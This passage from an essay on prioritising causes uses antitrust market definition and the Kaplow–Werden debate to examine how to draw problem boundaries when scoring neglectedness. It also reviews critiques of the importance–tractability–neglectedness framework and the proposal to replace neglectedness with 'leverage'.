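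Gregory Werden, an economist who worked in the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice for four decades, helped to write the 1982 guidelines that were meant to end this. The guidelines centered on the *hypothetical monopolist test*, which the department had devised in 1978 for a study of the coal industry. An official imagines that one company is the only seller of a group of products and considers whether it would raise prices by a small but significant amount, often 5%. If so many buyers would switch to something else that the increase would be unprofitable, the group is too narrow. The official then adds the next-best substitute and repeats the test. The market is usually the smallest group that passes.

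Suppose a company sells 1,000 canoes a year at $1,000 each, and each costs $600 to make, for a profit of $400,000. It raises the price to $1,050 and loses 200 buyers. It now earns $450 on each of 800 canoes, or $360,000, so the increase doesn't pay and canoes alone are not a market. Now suppose the same company also controls all the kayaks, with the same $400 profit on each, and 140 of the 200 lost buyers take a kayak. They bring in $56,000, the total rises to $416,000, and the increase pays. Canoes and kayaks together form the market. (This is a break-even version of the test. Officials are supposed to consider what price would maximise the monopolist's profit, which can give a somewhat different answer.)

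The 1982 guidelines also included a "circle principle": an official who includes one substitute in the market must also include any product that is at least as good a substitute for the starting product. Together with the preference for the smallest market, this gives one market for each starting product. The principle rules out the alarm market, where the Court skipped close substitutes and included distant ones. It would also rule out counting the agendas that share a label with agent foundations while leaving out others whose results would answer the same questions.

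A market is defined around a starting product, so the market around canoes may differ from the market around kayaks. The same is true of problems under the shared-opportunities rule. The right denominator for agent foundations is centred on agent foundations, and the projects it includes can also count toward other problems.

The current merger guidelines, which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 2023, are looser. In their section on markets, the department's *Market Definition*, the hypothetical monopolist test is one of four tools, and a market need not have exact edges. Officials may also define several valid markets, one inside another. Werden objected to the draft, which gave the example of one merger affecting markets for food, baked goods, cookies and premium low-fat chocolate chip cookies. He expected both sides to go back to picking whichever market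 suited them. Shapiro (2024), in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, liked other parts of the new text but thought that demoting the test might weaken enforcement against mergers. Lawyers still use the 2023 guidelines, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) cites them on mergers that rescue a failing company.

#### A market of one customer

Under the 2023 guidelines, a market can be as narrow as one customer if sellers negotiate a separate price with each. Such a market is as narrow as cause P, but it produces no infinite scores because officials don't measure a seller's position by what it has sold that customer. Under the approach that Werden describes, a supplier with no sales in an area is still a significant competitor there if it would start selling there when prices rose. The equivalent for P is to count the aid programmes that would reach P, as well as the money that has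 already reached P.

For convenience, officials also group products that aren't substitutes. A heart operation can't replace a hip operation, but the Department of Justice allows a "cluster market" for hospital care if the same hospitals compete on similar terms for both. "Infectious disease" could be a legitimate problem on the same grounds if its parts had similar scores, but rabies scores 10 and malaria 0.625.

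#### A version for funders

An evaluator could adapt the hypothetical monopolist test to problems. They would first draw the boundary around the work that the next dollar would pay for, then estimate how far the return on that dollar would fall if everybody outside the boundary spent 10% more. If it would fall by more than 5%, they would add the closest outside work and repeat the estimate.

In the example with invented overlaps for agent foundations, if only the eight people are inside the boundary, outsiders account for 19 of the 27 people who count. If the number of outsiders grew by 10%, the return would fall by 6.6%, so the boundary is too narrow. Once the three linked agendas are added, 23 people are inside, and 10% growth among the remaining 577 lowers the return by 4.1%, so the test stops there.

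If the evaluator had assumed 20% growth instead, the fall would have been 7.9% and the boundary would have kept expanding into the rest of technical safety. Both percentages are conventions, like the 5% price rise. But an evaluator can fix them before looking at any cause and apply them to every cause, which makes it harder to adjust a boundary to favour one.

### Kaplow's circle

The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow thinks courts should stop defining markets. In *Why (Ever) Define Markets?*, Kaplow (2010) argues that the purpose of defining a market is to estimate a company's market power, meaning its ability to keep prices above the competitive level. When a judge has to choose between a narrow and a broad market, the narrow one will usually overstate that power and the broad one will understate it, so the better market is the one with the smaller error. But the judge can't compare the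 errors without an estimate of the company's true market power, and a judge who has that estimate no longer needs to define a market.

Choosing a market after estimating the price rise can also make the decision worse. In Kaplow's example, the law forbids a merger that would raise prices by 5% or more, and the judge's best estimate is a rise of 10%. The narrow market implies a rise of 25% and the broad market a rise of 1%. The broad market's figure is closer to the best estimate (9 points away, compared with 15), so the judge picks that market, infers a rise of 1% and allows a merger that the best estimate would have blocked.

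A judge could avoid this by first deciding the right verdict and then announcing whichever market supports it. Kaplow grants that this gets the right answer, but only because the judge already had it. He also argues that poor evidence doesn't justify relying on a choice of market. If the judge has only a vague impression of what buyers would do, that impression is the best estimate available. Choosing a market can't add information to it, but he says it can hide how weak the evidence was, even from the judge.

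Werden replied that Kaplow had overlooked most of the reasons for defining markets. Wright (2012), in *Greg Werden in Defense of Defining Markets*, summarizes the main one as separating the active forces of competition from those in the background. An economist who models a merger has to hold some prices fixed and let others move, and the market definition separates the two groups. Courts also need to know whether market power will last. That depends on whether new companies could enter, which requires some idea of the market they would be entering. Werden added that Kaplow's direct method breaks down when the sellers of one product react strongly to the sellers of close substitutes. He thought that abandoning markets "would bring chaos to antitrust litigation."

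Neither Kaplow nor Werden changed his position much. In *Market Definition Alchemy*, Kaplow repeated his argument and said that his critics had not succeeded. Kaplow (2013), in *Market Definition*, called defining markets impossible and counterproductive. Werden answered in *The Relevant Market* that Kaplow had shown only that courts do not need the market for the one purpose Kaplow allows it, which comes close to accepting the circularity for that purpose. Werden had also agreed that courts can sometimes do without a market, for example when a merger has already happened and there is evidence of its effects.

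Werden is more convincing on what courts need, and Kaplow on what can be inferred from a market share. The two claims are compatible because a boundary can help organise an argument without providing any new information.

### Does the circle apply to problems?

The argument applies almost unchanged to problems, with marginal return in place of market power and neglectedness in place of market share. An evaluator who wants the boundary that gives the most accurate marginal return must already have an estimate of the marginal return. Kaplow also noticed that if a judge makes every correction properly, each possible market gives the same, correct answer, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Likewise, if an evaluator adjusts tractability correctly for each boundary, every boundary gives the same marginal return, as the example of the dollar spent on rabies showed.

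The neglectedness score of agent foundations, for example, depends heavily on whether past effort counts. To decide whether it should, an evaluator has to judge how much MIRI has already found or ruled out of what a new researcher might find. An evaluator who can judge that has done most of the work of estimating what the new researcher would achieve.

The adapted test for funders also discards information, as Kaplow would predict. It starts with overlaps that give a denominator of 27 people, then draws a boundary around 23. The 23 include people who only half overlap with agent foundations, and exclude 577 others whose small overlaps add up to the equivalent of 11.5 people. An evaluator who has the overlaps should use the 27 instead of drawing a boundary.

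Still, this circularity is less of a problem for funders than for judges in merger cases. A judge who has defined a market must usually draw the conclusion that the market shares imply, but a funder does not have to act on a neglectedness score. The funder can set the boundary by a fixed rule, without looking at the resulting score, and treat that score as one piece of evidence among several. If the score is far above the funder's own estimate, that is a reason to check both. The reasoning is circular when an evaluator picks the boundary to match an estimate and then cites the score as support for that estimate.

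A fixed rule also needs evidence that it works, which has to come from problems whose marginal returns have been measured independently. Evaluators could take several dozen health programmes with known costs per healthy year, score them under each rule, and see which rule's ranking best matches the ranking by cost. Health data can't show whether a rule that ranks malaria nets correctly would also rank research agendas correctly.

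Werden's point about background forces also has a counterpart. Suppose a funder knows that the next dollar would do equally well in either of two problems, one that already has $2 million and another that has $200 million. Under logarithmic returns, a gift of $10 million would earn on average 36% of the initial return in the small problem and 98% in the large one. To choose between them, the funder needs to know the denominator as well as the value of the next dollar. Kaplow could fairly reply that the funder should estimate the value of the whole $10 million directly. But that estimate would also depend on how much other work draws on the same opportunities. Funders therefore need to account for overlaps, even if they don't need sharp boundaries.

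### Starting from the decision

The remaining rule defines the problem to score as the smallest unit to which a person can direct their money or time. Someone who gives to a general fund for technical AI safety should score technical AI safety as a whole, because the fund's managers decide which work within it gets the money. A researcher who can choose an agenda should score individual agendas.

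Different people will then score different units, and they can all be right. Glasner and Sullivan defend a similar view of markets in *The Logic of Market Definition*. They think it is a mistake to look for natural markets that exist before anyone has a question about them. An economist defines a market relative to a particular theory of how a merger might do harm, so a merger that might do harm in two ways can have two relevant markets. Likewise, "How neglected is AI safety?" has no answer until somebody says which resources they are thinking of adding, and where.

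Under this rule, a donor who can send money straight to P may treat P as a unit, but a donor who can only give to a programme may not. The word "actually" matters because a charity can offset a donation marked for one problem. Suppose a charity spends $1 million of its $10 million budget on rabies, and a donor gives it another $1 million marked for rabies. If the charity then moves its own rabies money to other diseases, rabies still receives $1 million. The donor has funded the charity as a whole and should score it as a whole.

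When a choice only partly commits someone to an agenda, the right score is an average weighted by probability. For example, a student about to enter technical safety might see a 20% chance of ending up in agent foundations. On the optimist's numbers, that agenda scores 7.5 times the field's average and the rest of the field scores about 0.9 times. The student's expected score is therefore 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 2.2 times the average, so neither the field's score nor the agenda's would be right for this student.

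The rule fails for very small units. If a funder can pay one researcher to run one experiment, the unit is that experiment, which has no existing budget and an unknown scale. Scoring it as a problem brings back the difficulties of the first dollar, and the funder would do better to estimate the experiment's value directly. The rule also doesn't specify the denominator. Under it, the researcher should score agent foundations, but it is unclear whether to count eight, 27 or 600 people as working on it.

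Under the shared-opportunities rule, the decision determines what to score and overlaps determine which other work counts, so nobody is free to choose the boundary. People still have to make estimates, but they can argue about those with evidence, such as how often researchers in one agenda build on results from another. The consistency and equal-breadth rules leave the boundary open but limit the damage a bad choice can do. They are useful when nobody can estimate the overlaps, which at present is nearly always.

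For the researcher considering agent foundations, a denominator of 27 people instead of eight would cut the agenda's score by a factor of 3.4. The optimist's and the pessimist's scores would fall by the same factor, so the gap between them would not narrow.

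## Estimating projects directly instead of scoring problems

A researcher thinking of joining agent foundations could directly estimate what a year of their work there would achieve. If the estimate is good, it doesn't depend on whether eight, 27 or 600 people count as working on the agenda. Several critics of the ITN framework recommend this approach. They argue that people give their money and time to projects, so scoring the problem around a project is unnecessary.

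### Screening problems, then comparing solutions

The philosopher Michael Plant gives the most careful version of this argument in *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis (Plant, 2019). He asks how anyone can rank problems before looking at what people could do about them, and he divides the ranking into two stages.

In stage A, an evaluator discards a problem because of something that is true of all its solutions. Plant gives an example for each factor. He thinks gun control in America is a poor target because every solution needs political reform, and the opposition is too strong (tractability). If someone is already pulling a drowning child out of a pond, nobody else helps by jumping in (neglectedness). Saving a rare species of beetle may do so little good that no way of doing it could compete with the alternatives (scale).

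He compares this to choosing a holiday. A traveller can rule out a country because it is expensive or run by a dictator, without reading about its towns. But choosing between the remaining countries means comparing places within them, because the traveller will eventually visit a particular place.

Stage B ranks the problems that survive. 80,000 Hours' formula requires a number for each factor, and Plant doubts that anyone can supply the numbers without some solution in mind. To say what share of poverty an extra 1% of money would solve, an evaluator has to imagine the money paying for something. Because the aim is to do as much good as possible, the evaluator should imagine the best solution they know of, not a typical one. "Poverty is a higher priority than climate change" therefore means that the best solutions we know of for poverty are better than the best we know of for climate change.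 Plant adds that it would be odd to rank opera houses above poverty just because some opera house projects are better than some anti-poverty projects.

On this view, stage B is the same task as evaluating individual projects, except that people tend to do stage B in their heads and evaluate projects on paper. Plant recommends first discarding problems whose solutions are all clearly poor, then intuitively comparing the best solutions for the remaining problems, and finally checking those guesses with explicit calculations.

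This removes most of the boundary problem from stage B. In the invented region, rabies scored 10 and infectious disease as a whole scored 1. If rabies work is the best known way to fight infectious disease, Plant's method gives both problems the same value, because both have the same best solution. Splitting a problem more finely can't raise its value unless doing so helps the evaluator think of a solution they had missed.

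The boundary still matters in stage A. Discarding a problem is safe only if all its solutions are poor, and a broader problem has more solutions. An evaluator who discards "gun control" has not ruled out "gun deaths", because better trauma care might also reduce them.

Plant has two worries about the method. First, an evaluator who has overlooked an excellent project will rank the problem too low. If a category contains 100 possible projects, two of them excellent, an evaluator who examines ten at random has an 81% chance of missing both. Second, the evaluator is unlikely to find the mistake, because people stop searching a category once they have discarded it. Plant suspects that this helps explain why effective altruists overlooked mental health.

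In the discussion below the chapter, Plant favoured a "no shortcuts" approach. A problem can be large and neglected because it is intractable, so evaluators have to look at specific actions they could take. He admitted that this leaves them with little method for deciding which solutions to look at first, which he found unsatisfying.

### The case against scoring problems

Plant published the chapter in response to a post by John Halstead, who then worked with the research team at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Halstead keeps the three factors for coarse comparisons. He suggests first comparing problems by the ratio of scale to existing resources, then asking whether political opposition, weak incentives or the need for coordination could overturn that ranking. When the answer is unclear and a lot of money is at stake, he recommends estimating the marginal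 return directly.

A funder's choice between global poverty and climate change, for instance, could redirect tens of millions of dollars. He argues that to choose well, the funder has to know whether anyone can speed up economic growth, how much migration extreme warming would cause, and whether charities can influence energy innovation. Budgets and death tolls don't provide this information.

Halstead's examples show that a project's value can be estimated without assessing neglectedness. In one, the economist Lant Pritchett compared research on economic growth with the "Graduation" programme, an anti-poverty scheme that returned about $1.72 per dollar spent. Pritchett supposed that the world has 40,000 economists who each cost $150,000 a year, or $300 billion in total over 50 years. China's change of economic policy added about $14 trillion in output. If the economists together raised the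 chance of that change by 4 percentage points, they produced $560 billion in expected value, or about $1.87 per dollar, more than the Graduation programme returned.

Michael Dickens had already reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluation Frameworks* (2016). He accepted the three factors as a rough guide to causes but thought people applied them too widely, since donors usually choose between interventions. He preferred to estimate what an intervention has achieved so far, adjust for the strength of the evidence, and consider whether new donations would do as much good as past ones. He used a loose version of this method when he gave to Raising for Effective Giving, which raised money for other charities. His later defence of neglectedness against tlevin is compatible with this because it concerned interventions rather than broad causes.

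Arepo's *Against neglectedness* went further and proposed dropping neglectedness altogether. He thought an evaluator would learn more from even a shallow investigation of a field than from its budget. He also mocked the cancelling units, pointing out that anyone could multiply and divide the good done per dollar by the number of dragons in Westeros, the setting of *Game of Thrones*, and the equation would still hold.

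A commenter replied that people chose these factors because they found them easier to measure and compare than the whole. Two health programmes may have done similar amounts of good per dollar so far but differ greatly in how much more money they can absorb, and an evaluator can often find that out. This answers the joke about dragons, since nobody can learn anything about a programme from dragons. But it doesn't show that the factors are easier to estimate for every problem. Another defender said that "how much of AI safety would a doubling of resources solve?" was easier to answer than "how much would another $100 solve?" One reply was that both require a guess about how much money it would take to solve AI safety.

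Arepo's other objection concerns "clustered value" problems, which yield almost nothing until someone finishes the last piece. His examples include eliminating an infectious disease and building a safe AI. He argued that if a solution takes a fixed amount of work, every hour of it is equally valuable, so diminishing returns are largely irrelevant. That is right if people know how much work is needed and expect someone to finish it. If nobody knows how much is needed, which is closer to the situation with safe AI, Cotton-Barratt's threshold model applies, and the chance that the next dollar completes the work falls as spending grows.

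#### Neglected solutions in crowded problems

Direct estimates also avoid the mistake of rejecting a good project because its field is well funded. In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linda Linsefors notes that 80,000 Hours illustrates neglectedness with mass immunisation, which is a solution and not a problem. She imagines charities spending as much on disease as they do now, but on worse treatments. Disease would then be a crowded problem, but vaccination would be neglected and an excellent thing to fund.

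She also pointed out that every solution raises problems of its own. Vaccination is a solution to disease, but delivering vaccines is a problem, and part of that problem is persuading people to accept them. An evaluator can apply the same questions at any of these levels. One commenter took this to mean that a cause is just a cluster of solutions, grouped to suit whatever planning people are doing. The commenter said that 80,000 Hours groups solutions to suit career planning, while Open Philanthropy groups them by what its grantmakers can usefully specialise in.

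### Opportunities that nobody has listed

Linsefors gave two reasons why her proposal is hard to carry out. There are more solutions than problems, so listing them takes longer, and the list will leave out solutions nobody has thought of yet. These omissions matter most in research, where much of the value may come from ideas that do not exist when the research is funded.

Direct estimates are easier for established work. In reply to Dickens, a commenter from 80,000 Hours agreed that people comparing well-defined interventions with a track record should estimate benefits and costs directly. For new areas and new organisations, the commenter recommended paying more attention to the cause and the quality of the team. For example, Pritchett could put a number on the benefit of China's policy change only after it had happened, and nobody could have done so in 1960.

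Estimates of AI safety work face the same difficulty. *antimonyanthony's shortform*, a thread of short posts, reports finding no compelling estimate that an extra dollar or hour of alignment work competes with the best global health charities when only the near term counts. That is one reader's impression, and it leaves out the long-term benefits that many people in the field care about most. But counting the value of future generations would not make it easier to estimate the missing part, the effect of one more dollar on the outcome.

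Some decisions also last longer than any project. A student choosing a field may work in it for 20 years, during which the best projects will change several times. A donor to an organisation funds whatever it does next, which may be a modified version of its current project or a new, related one. The commenter from 80,000 Hours argued that giving to organisations in good causes is therefore more robust. A funder who stays in one cause also gains knowledge and contacts that help with the next grant, while one who funds unrelated projects has to start again each time.

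#### What a field shows about its projects

Information about a project's field can improve even a direct estimate of the project. Early estimates for untested projects are usually noisy, and the projects that look best tend to be those whose estimates are too high. So Dickens adjusts his estimates according to the strength of the evidence, which requires knowing what to expect from a typical project of the same kind.

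Suppose a project is estimated to be 100 times as good as some benchmark, and the uncertainty in that estimate is as large as the spread in value among projects in the field. A reasonable compromise is halfway between the estimate and the value of a typical project in the field, on a logarithmic scale. If typical projects are as good as the benchmark, the compromise is ten times the benchmark. If they are ten times as good, it is about 32 times. The total already spent on the field is one clue to the typical value of the remaining projects, and it is easy to find out.

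But this adjustment requires choosing a field. A new theoretical project on AI could count as technical AI safety, agent foundations or applied mathematics, and each would give a different typical value. An evaluator can combine these values, giving more weight to the fields that most resemble the project, but must still group projects somehow.

Knowing a project's field is more useful for estimating its value when projects differ more between problems than within them. In the discussion of Linsefors's post, Carl Shulman argued that most of the gain from the best global health charities comes from helping very poor people at all. He estimated that giving them cash does about 100 times as much good as extra spending by people in rich countries, and that malaria nets do over 1,000 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the advantage of nets therefore comes from choosing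 to help very poor people. Arepo replied that projects within global health also differ greatly, recalling a comparison in which malaria nets did about 100 times as well as antiretroviral drugs for HIV.

Both can be right, and an evaluator should then look at both levels. Shulman's category is informative because almost everything in it shares the advantage of helping people with low incomes. This reverses Plant's stage A, since a feature shared by all the solutions is a reason to keep the problem. A label such as "animal charities" is less informative because it covers both pet shelters and campaigns against factory farming.

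### Knowing what others already fund

An estimate of what a project adds also depends on what other people are doing. Plant accepts that an evaluator has to consider the resources going to a problem anyway to know a solution's counterfactual impact (the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it).

A commenter on *Against neglectedness* gave an example that shows both the advantage of a direct estimate and how it depends on other spending. In a poor village, each person's total welfare gain is 5 units from $1,000 in cash, 9 from $2,000, 12 from $3,000, 14 from $4,000 and 15 from $5,000. Everyone has already received $2,000, and a charity is considering giving each person another $1,000.

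Estimating the project directly gives 3 units per person (12 − 9). 80,000 Hours' formula, with tractability measured by a doubling of spending, gives 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5, because the scale is 15, doubling spending from $2,000 to $4,000 would solve a third of the problem, and $1,000 is half of that increase. The formula's result is too low because it averages the first extra $1,000 with the less valuable second one.

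The charity can get the right answer only if it knows about the earlier $2,000. If that money came from another programme and the charity counted only its own transfers, it would expect a gain of 5, a far larger error than the formula's. The charity therefore still has to decide which other payments to count, as it does when choosing the formula's denominator.

Pritchett's estimate also depends on where he drew a boundary. He counted the cost of every economist in the world against a single benefit, which is deliberately harsh on economics. If only a tenth of them did anything relevant to growth policy, the chance needed to match the Graduation programme falls from about 3.7 percentage points to about 0.4. But he calculated the average return on 50 years of work, and a donor today needs to know the return on the next dollar. If returns to economics are logarithmic and total spending on it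 has grown a thousandfold since the first useful work, the next dollar does about a seventh as much good as the average dollar did, and the chance needed rises from about 3.7 to about 25 percentage points. Halstead was right that Pritchett never appealed to neglectedness, but whether the conclusion holds for new money depends on how much work already exists.

Other funders' plans matter as well as their past spending. Suppose a project would do 100 units of good, and there is a 70% chance that another funder will pay for it if the donor doesn't. The other funder's next-best project would do 40 units. The donor's money then adds 30 units on average from the 30% chance that the project would otherwise go unfunded, plus 28 units from the 70% chance that it frees the other funder's money for the next-best project, for a total of 58. To estimate the 70% and the 40, the donor has to know who pays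 for projects like this one and what else they might support.

The number of people in a field is only a crude sign of whether someone else would do the work. Arepo pointed out that a newcomer is harder to replace in a field that is one third full than in one that is half full, even if the first has far more people. For example, a field with 1,000 people and room for 3,000 may need a newcomer more than one with 50 people and room for 100. But estimating how much room a field has requires a view about where the field ends. Like the rule of the smallest fundable unit, a direct estimate settles what to evaluate but not which other work to count.

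### Replacing neglectedness with leverage

Another proposal keeps the three-factor structure but changes the factor that causes most of the trouble. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, defined *leverage*, their replacement for neglectedness, as how much easier progress is now than on average over the whole problem. Write W for the work done so far, X for progress, X₀ for a full solution and W₀ for the total work that a full solution requires. Then:

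dX/dW = (X₀ ÷ W₀) × leverage, where leverage = (dX/dW) ÷ (X₀ ÷ W₀)

The first factor, average progress per unit of work, replaces tractability. If leverage is 3, the next hour achieves three times as much as the average hour.

MacAskill and colleagues had constant returns in mind. In that case, the standard definition makes a problem look more tractable as more people work on it, because a 1% increase in people then produces more progress. Leverage stays at 1, because every hour achieves as much as the average hour. Cause P also no longer gets an infinite score, since under the critic's assumptions leverage is 1 for P and every other cause.

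Leverage can also rise as more people join an effort. Gesink (2023), in *replace neglectedness*, wanted leverage to replace neglectedness everywhere and gave several examples of increasing returns. One person cannot repopulate an empty region after a disaster, and protesters who always join the smallest protest never reach a critical mass. Work to prevent human extinction may become more valuable as others succeed at it, because a safer world has more future people to protect.

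A commenter described a task that needs two people, such as carrying a log. The first person to arrive achieves nothing, so their leverage is 0. The second has a leverage of 2 because they complete the whole task with half of the work. Together, the two have a leverage of 1. A first volunteer who acted on their score of 0 would stay at home, unless they expected the second to come. So leverage handles increasing returns correctly but depends on how the evaluator groups the workers.

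Leverage also depends on how the evaluator defines the problem. Suppose that treating everyone in a district who is blind from cataracts would cost $10 million and add 50,000 years of healthy life, an average of $200 per healthy year. The next dollar would pay for easy operations at $100 per healthy year, so its leverage is 2. If the evaluator broadens the problem to every curable form of blindness, treatment might cost $90 million and add 150,000 healthy years, an average of $600. The next dollar would still pay for the same operations, but its leverage would be 6.

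Multiplying the three factors gives 0.01 healthy years per dollar in both cases, because the lower average cancels the higher leverage. But someone who compared problems by leverage alone could triple a problem's leverage by adding harder cases. If the evaluator adds people whose sight no treatment can restore, W₀ has no finite value, so the average is zero and the leverage is infinite. MacAskill and colleagues allow an evaluator to use "some relevant benchmark" instead of a full solution, which keeps the leverage finite but requires someone to choose the benchmark.

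Leverage also lacks the main practical advantage of neglectedness, that an evaluator can look up a budget or count staff without knowing dX/dW, what the next dollar will achieve. Calculating leverage requires dX/dW. Halstead objected to 80,000 Hours' formula that anyone who knows all three factors already knows the marginal return, and this objection applies more strongly to leverage because one of its factors contains the marginal return. For agent foundations, an evaluator can at least count the eight people in the labelled groups. To calculate the agenda's leverage, the evaluator would have to estimate what the ninth person would contribute and how much work a complete theory of agents would take.
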